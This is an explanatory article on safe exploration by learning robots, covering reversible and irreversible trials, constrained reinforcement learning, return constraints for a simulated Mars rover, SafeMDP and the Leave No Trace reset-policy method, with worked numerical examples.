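# Safe exploration by learning robots: reversible and irreversible trials, reset costs, and safety limits when the world changes

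## Why a robot's trial and error needs limits

Safe exploration is the study of how a machine can learn by trial and error without doing damage it cannot repair. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, observes what follows and adjusts its behaviour. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots at around five million. Most deployed robots still repeat a single task, such as spray-painting cars, and do not learn by trial and error. A robot for kitchens, hospital corridors or rough ground has to adapt to places its designers never saw, and trying things out is one of the main ways to adapt. Some of what it tries will go wrong, so researchers restrict what a learning robot may try.

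### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

When a robot arm learns to put a mug on a shelf, its *state* is the whole situation at one moment, including the angles of its joints, the position of the mug, and how fast everything is moving. An *action* is the command sent to the motors for the next fraction of a second. After each action, the robot is in a new state and receives a *reward*, a number its designers use to score what happened, perhaps 1 when the mug stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and the robot learns by changing that rule to increase the total reward.

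Most steps on the way to the shelf earn no reward, which makes it hard to tell a good step from a bad one. A *value function* helps by estimating, for each state, how much reward will follow if the robot keeps following a given policy. The value is high when the robot holds the mug firmly above the shelf and zero when the mug is in pieces on the floor. Later rewards usually count for slightly less. The standard formula multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

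Together, the states, actions, rewards and dynamics form a Markov decision process, or MDP. The dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and action. The learner does not know them at the start and must learn them by *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain.

Training normally runs in *episodes*, which are attempts of limited length, with a *reset* after each one that returns the robot and scene to a known starting state. A reset takes no effort in simulation, but on a real robot it requires people, as *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out. For example, someone may have to pick up a dropped mug.

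### Ergodicity, and why robots lack it

The simplest way to explore is to take a random action now and then. More efficient methods give the learner a bonus for going where it has rarely been. One of them, R-MAX, adds the largest possible reward to every transition the learner does not yet know well, so unfamiliar places score highly until the learner has visited them often enough to know what is there.

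Methods of this kind have strong theoretical guarantees, but the proofs tend to assume *ergodicity*, which *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) singles out as the weak point. A Markov decision process is ergodic in their sense if, for any two states, some policy is certain to lead from the first to the second. Informally, they say that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually".

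The proofs depend on there being a way back from bad states, because a learner that gives unknown states high scores has to enter a bad one to find out that it is bad. If the learner can get back, it has wasted some steps, but if it can't, it never makes the remaining visits that the proofs require and the guarantee no longer holds.

Irreversible mistakes seldom matter in a simulator, because a restart puts everything back. Moldovan and Abbeel give the physical examples of a helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover by itself from a crash, and a careful skier, who stays out of a valley that has no lift. A learner can also get stuck without breaking anything. One test maze in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) has trenches in which the learner can move freely but which it cannot leave without a reset. Moldovan and Abbeel proposed allowing only exploration that leaves the learner able to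 return home with a chosen probability, and they tried this on simulated Martian terrain.

### Clearance, recoverability and reversibility

"Safe" can mean several things during a robot's trial. *Clearance* is the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle or forbidden region. A state is *recoverable* if some available controller can bring the robot from it to safety without violating a limit on the way. An exploratory action is a *reversible probe* if the robot or a person can undo its effects with bounded effort. It is an *irreversible probe* if no available behaviour restores the earlier options.

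Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, uses a car to distinguish clearance from recoverability. The car is still several metres from a wall, so it has clearance, but it cannot recover because it is going too fast for any braking or steering to prevent the crash. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. The situation is also irreversible, since nothing the car can do will undo the wreck.

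On a straight road, a car with speed v and maximum deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Suppose the car is moving at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres. If a wall is 15 metres away, clearance minus stopping distance is −10 metres, and the negative value means the car will hit the wall even if it brakes as hard as it can.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which Derajić builds on, generalises this subtraction. It gives every state a value equal to the clearance minus a correction for the robot's dynamics and the strength of its motors or brakes. The correction is never negative, so clearance alone can overstate how safe a robot is but never understate it. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) uses the term *viability kernel* for the set of states from which a system can avoid failure at all times.

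A robot's situation can also be recoverable when it has almost no clearance and has done something it can't undo. For example, an arm that has just knocked a mug off a table and broken it, and whose gripper is now a millimetre above the table top, can still lift away at any moment.

A robot can violate a safety limit in a way that is still reversible. For example, a small walking robot might trip over on a rubber mat. Once its body is a centimetre from the ground, no motor command can prevent contact, which its designers count as a violation. A second later, the robot gets up undamaged and the mat is unchanged.

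So a check on one of these properties is poor evidence about the others. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, for example, the arm could return to its starting pose after every task even when objects were off the table and out of reach.

Undoing a reversible action also has a cost, which may be uncertain. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) is a paper in planning theory rather than robotics, and its running example is a shopping program. The program can undo adding an item to the cart in one step of cost 1 from either possible outcome. Once an order has shipped, the program has to return the item at a cost of 10, search again for 1 and add the item to the cart again for 1, so undoing the order costs at least 12. But the item may become unavailable just before it reaches the cart, and the program then has to start the search over,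 possibly many times, so the total cost has no upper bound.

Canonaco and colleagues call an action weakly reversible if every outcome has some path back, and strongly reversible if a policy guarantees the return. Placing the order counts as strongly reversible, assuming that repeated attempts eventually succeed, but no fixed number of attempts is guaranteed to be enough. Similarly, a robot arm that has dropped a slippery block will probably recover it, but nobody can guarantee how many tries it will take.

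### Limits on the average and limits at every step

A common way to put safety into reinforcement learning is to add a cost alongside the reward, such as 1 for each collision. Designers then look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost per episode is at most a threshold d. This is called a *constrained MDP*. The constraint limits the average cost across episodes, not the cost of each one, so with d = 0.05, a policy that crashes once in every twenty episodes meets the limit exactly.

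Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms satisfy the safety limit only at the end of training and may break it while learning. Their own method requires every policy that the robot runs during training to comply, though the limit is still on expected cost.

Designers can instead limit the probability that anything goes wrong in an episode. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this differs from limiting the expected cost. Suppose policy A scrapes the wall ten times in one of every hundred episodes and never in the others, while policy B scrapes it once in one of every ten episodes. Both average 0.1 scrapes per episode, but 99% of A's episodes have no scrapes, compared with 90% of B's. A tight enough limit on the average does also limit the probability,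 because the chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations.

Another option is to cap the cost of the worst single step. *MDPO* (2026) combines this cap with one on total discounted cost and identifies when the step cap makes the total cap redundant. If no step costs more than D, the discounted total cannot exceed D/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 that is 100 times D, so a cap of 0.1 per step keeps the total within 10. But a total cap of 10 still allows a single step that costs 10. In *MDPO*'s formulation, even the worst-step limit is an expectation over many runs, so it is less strict than its name suggests.

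To enforce a limit at every step of every run, engineers usually define a *safety envelope*, the set of states or actions within which the robot may explore. A *safety filter* checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would leave the envelope. This suits irreversible harm better than a limit that holds only on average, because a wrecked robot has no further episodes to average over. But the filter needs some knowledge of what each action will do. Vignola and colleagues point out that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about the unknown dynamics.

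### How small irreversible risks add up

Suppose each trial has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible loss and the trials are independent. The chance of completing n trials without a loss is then 0.99^n, which is about 50% for 69 trials, 37% for 100 trials, and roughly 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 trials.

Learning often takes far more than 1,000 trials. In one comparison, Wu and colleagues trained simulated arms for 2.9 million steps, or about 36,000 attempts at 80 steps each. For a real robot to have a 99% chance of completing that many attempts intact, its risk of damage could be no more than about 1 in 3.6 million per attempt.

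The time lost to reversible mishaps grows in proportion to the number of trials, whereas the chance of having avoided an irreversible loss shrinks multiplicatively. If one trial in a hundred ends with a dropped block that takes 30 seconds to pick up, the robot loses an average of 30 seconds per 100 trials. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot in service that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of those mistakes are irreversible.

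A high average reward can hide the risk that a robot will be destroyed. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average (0.99 × 90), compared with 80 for the safe route, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

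The trouble is that the per-trip figure assumes a working robot at the start of every trip. Over its whole life, the robot on the direct route collects 8,910 points on average, however long the experiment lasts. The safe route passes that total after 112 trips, and in expected running total it is already ahead by the 23rd. (Baumann and colleagues apply "ergodic" to rewards: one robot's long-run average should equal the average over many robots. A state with no way out can break that property as well as Moldovan and Abbeel's.)

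Independence between trials is a strong assumption, and a robot that learns may do better than it implies. If the risk fell with experience, to 1%/k on trial k, the robot would have about a 95% chance of surviving 100 trials. This is the best argument for starting with reversible trials, since what the robot learns from them can lower the risk of later, irreversible ones. But the risk can also rise if the robot moves into less familiar territory as it improves.

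### Four kinds of distribution shift

Every limit is based on data or a model from particular conditions. *Distribution shift* is a difference between those conditions and the robot's current ones.

Wind, a heavier load or a slippery floor can change a robot's dynamics, so that the same command has a different result. If rain halves the deceleration of the car described above, its stopping distance doubles from 25 to 50 metres, and it can no longer stop before a wall 30 metres ahead.

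A change in geometry means that obstacles have different positions or shapes. *SAFTER* (2026), for example, includes tests on obstacle layouts that differ from the training maps to a low, medium or high degree. A change in appearance, such as new lighting or an unfamiliar colour, alters the camera image but may leave the physics the same. Real tests often combine the two, since an unfamiliar object usually differs in both shape and appearance.

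The last kind comes from the robot itself, which visits different states and leaves the scene in a different condition as its policy changes. Wu and colleagues measured the effect in simulation, on pick-and-place tasks that each began where the previous one had stopped. They trained OpenVLA, a widely used vision-language-action model (a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements). Its success rate was 65% when the scene was reset before every task, 37% with a reset every four tasks, and 0% with a reset every 32 tasks. Objects had spread across the table or left the arm's reach, and the arm was starting from poses unusual in the model's original training data.

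Returning only the arm to its usual pose between tasks, which doesn't require a person, raised the success rate of another model, SpatialVLA, by 25 percentage points when the scene was reset every four tasks. With resets every 32 tasks, also resetting the scene whenever an object had fallen off the table or out of reach raised SpatialVLA's success rate from 14% to 64%. Policies trained with a reset every four tasks, which left the table untidy in between, coped better with unfamiliar layouts than policies that had always started from a tidy table.

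A safety filter can cause the same kind of shift. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested this on a real arm whose policies came from human demonstrations, not reinforcement learning. An obstacle blocked the direct path to the goal. When a model called π0.5 had to put a sponge in a basket, the unfiltered arm hit the obstacle in all 20 runs but still finished the task in six. With the filter on, the arm never collided but finished the task only once. The filter's corrections had pushed it into positions that the demonstrations barely covered.

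The drop in successes varied with the model and the task. The model GR00T N1.5 went from seven successes to eight on the sponge task, no real difference in 20 runs, but fell from 14 to eight when closing a drawer. Huang and colleagues then kept the filter but changed the training demonstrations to show several ways round an obstacle. With these demonstrations, π0.5 finished the sponge task in 15 of 20 runs, still without a collision.

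## Exploring only where return is possible: a simulated Mars rover

Designers can give a robot a list of things to avoid, such as walls and stairs, but the list will miss whatever they did not think of. Kruusmaa, Gavshin and Eppendahl (2007), in *Don't Do Things You Can't Undo*, proposed replacing the list with the single rule that the robot should avoid actions it cannot undo. By this rule, falling down the stairs is bad because the robot does not know how to climb back up.

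### A robot that learns which moves it can undo

Their *reversibility model* is a set of paired actions. Each pair matches an action in some state with another action that should return the robot to that state. The robot tries the pairs and drops any that leave its sensor readings too different from those at the start.

Kruusmaa and colleagues used a Khepera II, a wheeled robot about 7 centimetres across with eight proximity sensors. Its initial model used only its wheel counters, and in that model driving backward always undoes driving forward. When the state also included the proximity readings, some pairs of opposite moves no longer cancelled out, generally because the robot had hit something. Suppose an object is 8 units ahead and the robot drives forward 10, pushing the object 2 units. After the robot backs up 10, its wheel counters read zero again, but the object is now 10 units away.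 So a robot that avoids irreversible moves also avoids pushing things, even without a built-in definition of a collision.

For comparison, the researchers trained a simple reinforcement learner on the same movements, with a penalty of 5 for each collision. When the robot could only drive back and forth, both methods predicted collisions with about 80% accuracy within 200 to 300 steps. When it could also turn, their accuracy took around 2,000 steps to level off. The robot learned the general rule about as quickly as the specific one, even though it could test a reversal only on every third step.

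The wheels sometimes got stuck on the uneven floor, and then every action looked perfectly reversible, because a robot that can't move always ends where it started. A more basic limitation is that the robot had to make moves to learn which ones it couldn't undo. That does little harm when a tiny robot bumps into a wall, but a rover at the edge of a crater has to predict, before it sets off, whether it can return.

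### The return constraint

Moldovan and Abbeel made this prediction part of planning. Their rover has a *belief* β, a probability distribution over the ways the world might work, including the heights of places it has not seen. It plans an outbound policy π_o for exploring and a return policy π_r for getting back to its home state s₀. At a random time T, somebody recalls the rover from whatever state S_T it has reached. The outbound policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy for which

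E_β[ Pr(π_r reaches s₀ from S_T) ] ≥ δ

The average covers both the possible worlds and the places the outbound policy might have taken the rover by time T. The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step. In the Mars experiment γ = 0.999, so the recall comes after about 1,000 steps on average.

The rover must use the same return policy in every possible world. Suppose it knows that one of two paths leads out of a valley and the other leads to a dead end it could not leave. A way home exists, but the rover has only a 50% chance of picking it. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore rejected the weaker requirement that each possible world contain some way back.

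Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any policy meets the exact δ-safety constraint is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. They showed that a solver for this problem could also solve 3SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. In their construction, each move works only if a particular variable is true, and the rover does not know the values. A route home exists in at least one possible world exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

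### A one-way ledge

In Moldovan and Abbeel's grid world, each square has a height from 1 to 5, and an unseen square is equally likely to have any of the five. The rover can drive down any drop but can climb only one level at a time. Suppose it is on a plateau of height 3, next to a pit of height 1. The only way out of the pit is a ramp with one unseen square. The rover can climb the ramp for four of that square's five possible heights, so its true chance of returning from the pit is 80%.

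The pit contains 12 unseen squares and the rest of the plateau has 30, but those in the pit are closer. An optimistic explorer, which follows the bonus for unseen squares, drives into the pit first. In four worlds out of five it climbs out and eventually sees all 42 squares. In the fifth it can't get out and sees only 12, so the average is 36.

A constrained explorer with δ = 0.9 stays on the plateau until it has seen the missing square of the ramp. If the ramp is usable, it goes down and sees all 42 squares. Otherwise it sees only the 30 on the plateau, so its average is 39.6. With 30 squares in the pit and 12 on the plateau, the averages would be swapped. The constraint can therefore reduce coverage, but in this example it always prevents the rover from getting stuck.

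The constrained explorer needs to estimate its chance of return before it decides whether to enter the pit. The ramp is either usable or not, so trying again doesn't help. Averaging the possible worlds into one model would wrongly make return look certain, because each attempt at the ramp would succeed with probability 0.8 and the rover could keep trying until it succeeded.

Moldovan and Abbeel kept the averaged model but added a penalty for each uncertain move:

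σ = Σ E_β[ min(0, P − p) ]

Here P is the unknown true probability of an outcome, p is its average under the belief, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The ramp has two outcomes, getting up and staying put. The probability of getting up is 0 in one world in five, which is 0.8 below its average, contributing −0.16. The probability of staying put is 0 in four worlds in five, which is 0.2 below its average, contributing another −0.16. The penalty is therefore −0.32 per attempt. Under the averaged model, the rover needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the estimated chance of return is 1 − 1.25 × 0.32 = 0.6.

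The estimated chance of return, 0.6, is below the true chance of 0.8. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that estimates of this kind are never too high. One of their own grids also had a true return chance of 0.8, and they report that the explorer made the move only when δ was 0.6 or less. Using this estimate makes the problem solvable, but in this case it puts the risk of failure at 0.4, twice the real risk of 0.2.

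Planning then takes two stages. The rover computes the best return policy in the penalised model, which gives every state a cautious return score. It then looks for the outbound policy with the most reward and exploration bonus among those whose average return score, after penalties, is at least δ. This second problem is a constrained MDP, which standard methods can solve. The rover takes one step, updates its belief and plans again. (Later methods learn the return behaviour by practice instead of computing it from a map.)

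### Results on grids and Martian terrain

Moldovan and Abbeel tested explorers on random grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, some of which were inaccessible. Explorers with the safety constraint uncovered more of the map, because those without it got stuck early. In one grid, the constrained explorer initially ruled out a move for lack of a known return path, then allowed it after seeing more of the map.

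The researchers simulated a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars using height data from HiRISE, a camera orbiting the planet. They divided the area into squares 20 metres wide, about the distance the Mars Science Laboratory rover could cover before new instructions arrived from Earth. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The researchers measured how much 15,000 steps of exploration reduced the entropy of the rover's height map, which measures how uncertain the map still was.

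| Required chance of return (δ) | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the averaged model without penalties did equally badly, even with δ set to 0.98. With δ = 1, exploration was impossible. The rover did best when it was allowed up to a 30% estimated chance of not getting back, a risk few people would accept for a real rover. The comparison also covers only one area, and it measures how much information was gained without counting how many rovers were lost.

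The published algorithm resets "home" to the rover's current square at every step, so the limit applies to each new plan rather than to the whole mission. If 100 successive plans each used the full 2% risk allowed by δ = 0.98, the rover would have a 13% chance of avoiding a loss. This is a worst case, because most steps cross familiar ground and add little risk. Resetting home also means that a rover at the bottom of a crater can satisfy the constraint by staying where it is, much as the Khepera's moves looked reversible when its wheels were stuck.

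Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, avoid this build-up of risk over many steps by requiring a high probability that no action in the whole run is dangerous.

### Learning what is safe as well as what is reachable

A rover can damage itself on a slope even if it could have driven home afterwards. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore treats safety and the ability to return as separate requirements. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, is given where each move leads but not which moves are safe. A *safety function* r gives each state a score, which must stay above a threshold h. The rover estimates r from noisy measurements with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of plausible values for unmeasured states.

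SafeMDP adds a new state to its safe set only if the state passes three tests:

- **Safety:** the score must be above h even on a cautious estimate. If the score changes by at most L per metre, a state at distance d from a measured one can score at most L × d less.
- **Reachability:** the rover must be able to get there in one step from the existing safe set.
- **Returnability:** there must be a path back to that set through states that also pass the safety test.

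The rover heads for the state it is most uncertain about, among those whose measurement might enlarge the safe set, and takes the shortest safe path there. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with a chosen high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a set accuracy. The proof requires a starting set of safe, mutually reachable states and correct limits on how irregular the safety function can be.

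In simulation, a rover using SafeMDP explored a 120-by-70-metre area of Martian terrain divided into 1-metre squares. Over 525 iterations, it covered more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. Without the returnability test, the rover quickly reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the slope limit, it crossed the rim of a crater and then attempted an unsafe move. When it chose measurements without considering whether they might enlarge the safe set, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

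The experiment was less strict than the theorem. Turchetta and colleagues fixed the lower bound at about 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, and a normally distributed value falls below that bound about 8% of the time. They aimed for safety at each iteration, not over the whole run. They also had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good coverage, and a rover on unknown ground would have no trial runs for such tuning.

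Requiring a return path also keeps the robot out of what Roderick and colleagues call *safe islands*, even if the best place to work is on one. These are regions where the robot could operate safely forever but from which it could not safely return.

### Why an agent that tries everything gets destroyed

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that it is dangerous to demand an agent that never misses such an opportunity. They call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from its current situation. A computable environment is one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Such environments include worlds whose rules suddenly change.

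Their theorem has one further condition, the *No Heaven assumption*. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and no course of action in the true environment may have a value that approaches 1, which would mean nearly perfect rewards from then on. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that after some time the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause the event with more than a negligible probability.

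If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could normally find a way to destroy itself.

The proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has driven off a certain kind of ledge n times, with poor results. There is a computable world that matches all its experience so far but in which one more attempt leads to perfect rewards forever. An agent with a guarantee for every computable world must allow for this one, so it must eventually try again, however large n is. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. A second theorem gives a slightly weaker result for agents that only become optimal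 on average over time.

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover avoids this fate because it isn't asymptotically optimal. It won't go down a ledge if it is unlikely to get back up, even if there is something valuable at the bottom. The theorem suggests that a better algorithm could not avoid such missed opportunities altogether. Asymptotic optimality also doesn't protect an agent from traps, since a trapped agent counts as optimal once no other policy could do better from there.

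One objection is that "every computable environment" is far too broad. In the discussion of a forum post about the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one reader argued that the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so a real agent can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen replied that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, an agent must still choose between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. The reader is right that the theorem does not cover an agent that can rule out strange worlds in advance, but that agent's safety depends on what it already knows.

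Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent, which weighs possibilities by prior probability. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, though it may never start paying. Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt has an expected value of at most about 0.46, so the agent does better to stop exploring. Whether it stops at the right time depends on its prior.

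### Prior knowledge or a mentor

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the difficulty to a "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. Without further information, no algorithm can guarantee the right choice. The agent needs prior knowledge, outside help, or a world in which it can recover from errors.

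The rover methods rely on prior knowledge. SafeMDP needs its safe starting set and its limits on irregularity. Roderick and colleagues point out that Moldovan and Abbeel's rover knows in advance how terrain features determine the result of a move. Roderick and colleagues' own method uses analogies. The agent learns the dynamics where it knows it is safe and transfers them to similar but dangerous situations, as a tightrope walker practises on a rope a few feet off the ground. Somebody still has to tell the agent how similar the safe and dangerous situations are.

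Cohen prefers to leave exploration to a person or another trusted entity, as the forum post recommends: "Exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from what the mentor does. They tested it in a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap with a permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, while deferring to the mentor on only about 7% of steps. Mentee still has no general safety guarantee, because it can enter a trap when it acts on mistaken predictions.

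Plaut and colleagues proved a stronger result for an agent that never gets a reset and may never see the same state twice. The agent asks for help when its situation is too far from any in which the mentor has demonstrated the action it is considering. Over T steps, its total shortfall relative to the mentor and its number of questions both grow more slowly than T, so their averages per step go to zero. But for states with n dimensions, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks only as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps with two dimensions and about four million times as many with ten. This is a worst-case bound, but a robot arm's joint angles and speeds alone can have more than ten dimensions.

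### When the terrain beliefs are wrong

The return constraint limits the risk the rover estimates, which may differ from the actual risk. Suppose the rover passes 20 ledges and estimates an independent 98% chance of returning from each. By that estimate, it has a 67% chance of returning from all of them. If the real chance is 90% per ledge, the overall chance is only 12%, even though every plan satisfied the constraint. An overcautious estimate does not strand the rover, but it can keep the rover away from the ground where it would have discovered the error.

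SafeMDP has the same problem with its assumed limits on irregularity. Suppose a place is safe if its score is at least 0, the rover's cautious estimate for its own position is 2, and SafeMDP assumes that scores change by at most 1 per metre. It then counts everywhere within 2 metres as safe. If scores can actually change by 2 per metre, a place 2 metres away might score −2.

The width of the Gaussian process's ranges depends on a related bound on the function's overall roughness. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) examines SafeOpt, the method that SafeMDP extends, and finds that an invalid bound easily leads to safety violations and an overly cautious one can stop exploration. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers currently cannot derive a valid bound from what they typically know about a system. *Safe exploration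 in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) offers a method that estimates the bound from data instead, with a proof of safety.

Even an accurate belief about heights and slopes doesn't reveal dangers such as soft sand. In 2009 the real Mars rover Spirit, which people directed from Earth, was driving beside a low plateau when its wheels broke through a crust into soft sand, as NASA described in January 2010. Months of attempts to free it failed, and on 26 January 2010 NASA declared it a "stationary research platform", Scientific American's *Unfree Spirit* reported.

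Even the rover's own abilities can be uncertain. Moldovan and Abbeel put the steepest slope that the Mars Science Laboratory could climb without slipping at 5 degrees. Turchetta and colleagues, citing the same engineering guide, gave its maximum as 30 degrees and set their threshold at 25. A rover that drives down a 15-degree slope therefore can't climb back up in the first simulation but can in the second. Neither algorithm revises the limit from experience. A rover could test the limit reversibly by trying to climb such a slope from level ground with a known way home. If it failed, it would probably lose only some time, whereas a rover that first tries the slope from the bottom of a crater may never get out.

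## Learning to undo a trial and when to ask for help: Leave No Trace and PAINT

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover can compute a route home because it has a grid map and a model of its own moves. A robot arm that pushes a puck around a table has no such map, and its position and speed vary continuously, so a planner cannot check its states one by one. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) had a simulated robot practice returning to its starting state while it learned the task.

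They wanted to save human labour as well as avoid damage, since a stuck robot learns nothing until somebody resets it. Like Kruusmaa and colleagues, they also wanted to avoid hand-written lists of dangers, which soon need exceptions. For example, a rule that a robot should not hit itself needs an exception for clapping.

### A forward policy and a reset policy

Leave No Trace trains two policies on the same robot. The *forward policy* attempts the task, and the *reset policy* tries to return the robot and the scene to the start. In the puck task, the forward policy earns more reward as the puck gets closer to the goal, and the reset policy earns more as it gets closer to its starting place. Training repeats these steps:

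1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. A learned value function estimates how well the reset policy would do after that action. If the estimate is below a threshold, Q_min, the robot does not take the action and the reset policy takes over. This is an *early abort*.
3. If there is no early abort, the forward policy continues until its time runs out, and then the reset policy takes over.
4. The reset policy tries to get back to the start within a fixed number of steps.
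5. If its last N attempts have all failed, a person resets the scene. Otherwise the forward policy starts again from wherever the reset policy finished.

The value function in step 2 is a *Q-function*, which scores an action in a given state, not just the state. If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, the Q-function estimates the probability that a reset will succeed after that action. With Q_min = 0.4, the robot will not push the puck towards the table's edge if the Q-function estimates a 30% chance of retrieving it.

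In the more complex tasks, the reset policy received a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and the discount factor was 0.99, so Q-values ranged from 0 to 100. The usual threshold was 10. Suppose for simplicity that the reset policy receives no reward until it arrives and 1 per step afterward. A guaranteed return that takes k steps then has a Q-value of 100 × 0.99^k. A threshold of 10 allows returns of up to 229 steps, while a threshold of 80 allows only 22. But a 10% chance of an immediate return also has a Q-value of 10, so the threshold does not distinguish a slow return from an unlikely one.

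The estimates are least reliable where the robot has little experience. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained 20 Q-functions from different random starting weights, so that their estimates would tend to differ in unfamiliar states. A pessimistic rule aborts if any of the 20 estimates is below the threshold, a realist rule if their mean is below it, and an optimistic rule only if all of them are. In a small grid world, the robot explored efficiently only with the optimistic rule, and with the other two it failed to solve the task at high thresholds. In the continuous tasks, the choice of rule made little difference. But with a single Q-function instead of 20, the robot failed to learn the puck task and still needed many manual resets.

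Step 5 treats repeated failure as a sign that the robot is in an irreversible state. The sign is imperfect because a better reset policy might have found a way back. A larger N means fewer calls for help, but the robot spends longer in states it really can't leave.

### Fewer manual resets in simulation

Eysenbach and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation. In one grid, two goal squares gave the same reward, but the robot could leave only one of them. The forward policy favored neither, and early aborts kept the robot away from the one it couldn't leave. In another grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task.

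Two of the five continuous tasks, catching a ball in a cup and inserting a peg in a hole, were fully reversible. In one of the other three, an arm could knock a puck out of its workspace, and in the remaining two, a running or walking robot could jump off a cliff.

The ball task shows why a reset policy is useful even when nothing can go permanently wrong. A robot with only a forward policy never learned to catch the ball when the ball started below the cup. Once the ball was in the cup, the robot got the most reward by keeping it there, so it got no more practice at catching. With a reset policy to let the ball out, the robot learned the task without manual resets.

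On the puck task, Leave No Trace learned somewhat more slowly than standard training, which resets the scene after every episode, but it eventually earned the same reward with half as many manual resets. With the "cheetah", one of the cliff robots, it needed about a tenth as many resets and earned substantially more reward, probably because it wasted less time at the bottom of the cliff.

On the puck task, Leave No Trace needed 64% fewer manual resets than standard training when it allowed one reset attempt before calling for help. Allowing four attempts reduced the number by another factor of 2.5, to about 14% of the standard number, but lowered the reward by less than 25%. For the cheetah, more attempts brought manual resets close to zero without changing the reward. Raising the threshold to 80 on the puck task reduced manual resets by a third with almost no loss of reward.

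These figures are medians over the runs that solved the task, out of five runs with different random seeds. In most experiments, all five succeeded.

Early aborts can also make a hard task easier to learn. In the peg task, Eysenbach and colleagues swapped the roles, so the forward policy removed the peg and the reset policy put it back. At first, aborts stopped the removal while the peg was still close to the hole, so the reset policy had only a short distance to cover. As the reset policy improved, the aborts came later and it practised from further away. A robot that always started with the peg outside the hole never learned to insert it.

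### Learning where return fails by failing to return

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a robot using this method cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has entered that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset.

Suppose the robot has never pushed the puck near the edge of the table. Its Q-functions have no data from there, so they may give a high score to a push that sends the puck over the edge. The puck falls, the reset policy fails to retrieve it, and a person puts it back. After training on that failure, the Q-functions give similar pushes lower scores. If the Q-functions don't generalise well, the robot may have to make the same mistake at another edge to learn to avoid it there.

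If scores started low everywhere, the robot would abort too early and never find out which unfamiliar states are safe. This is probably why the two more cautious rules failed in the grid at high thresholds. Disagreement between the Q-functions can show that a state is unfamiliar, but not whether it is dangerous.

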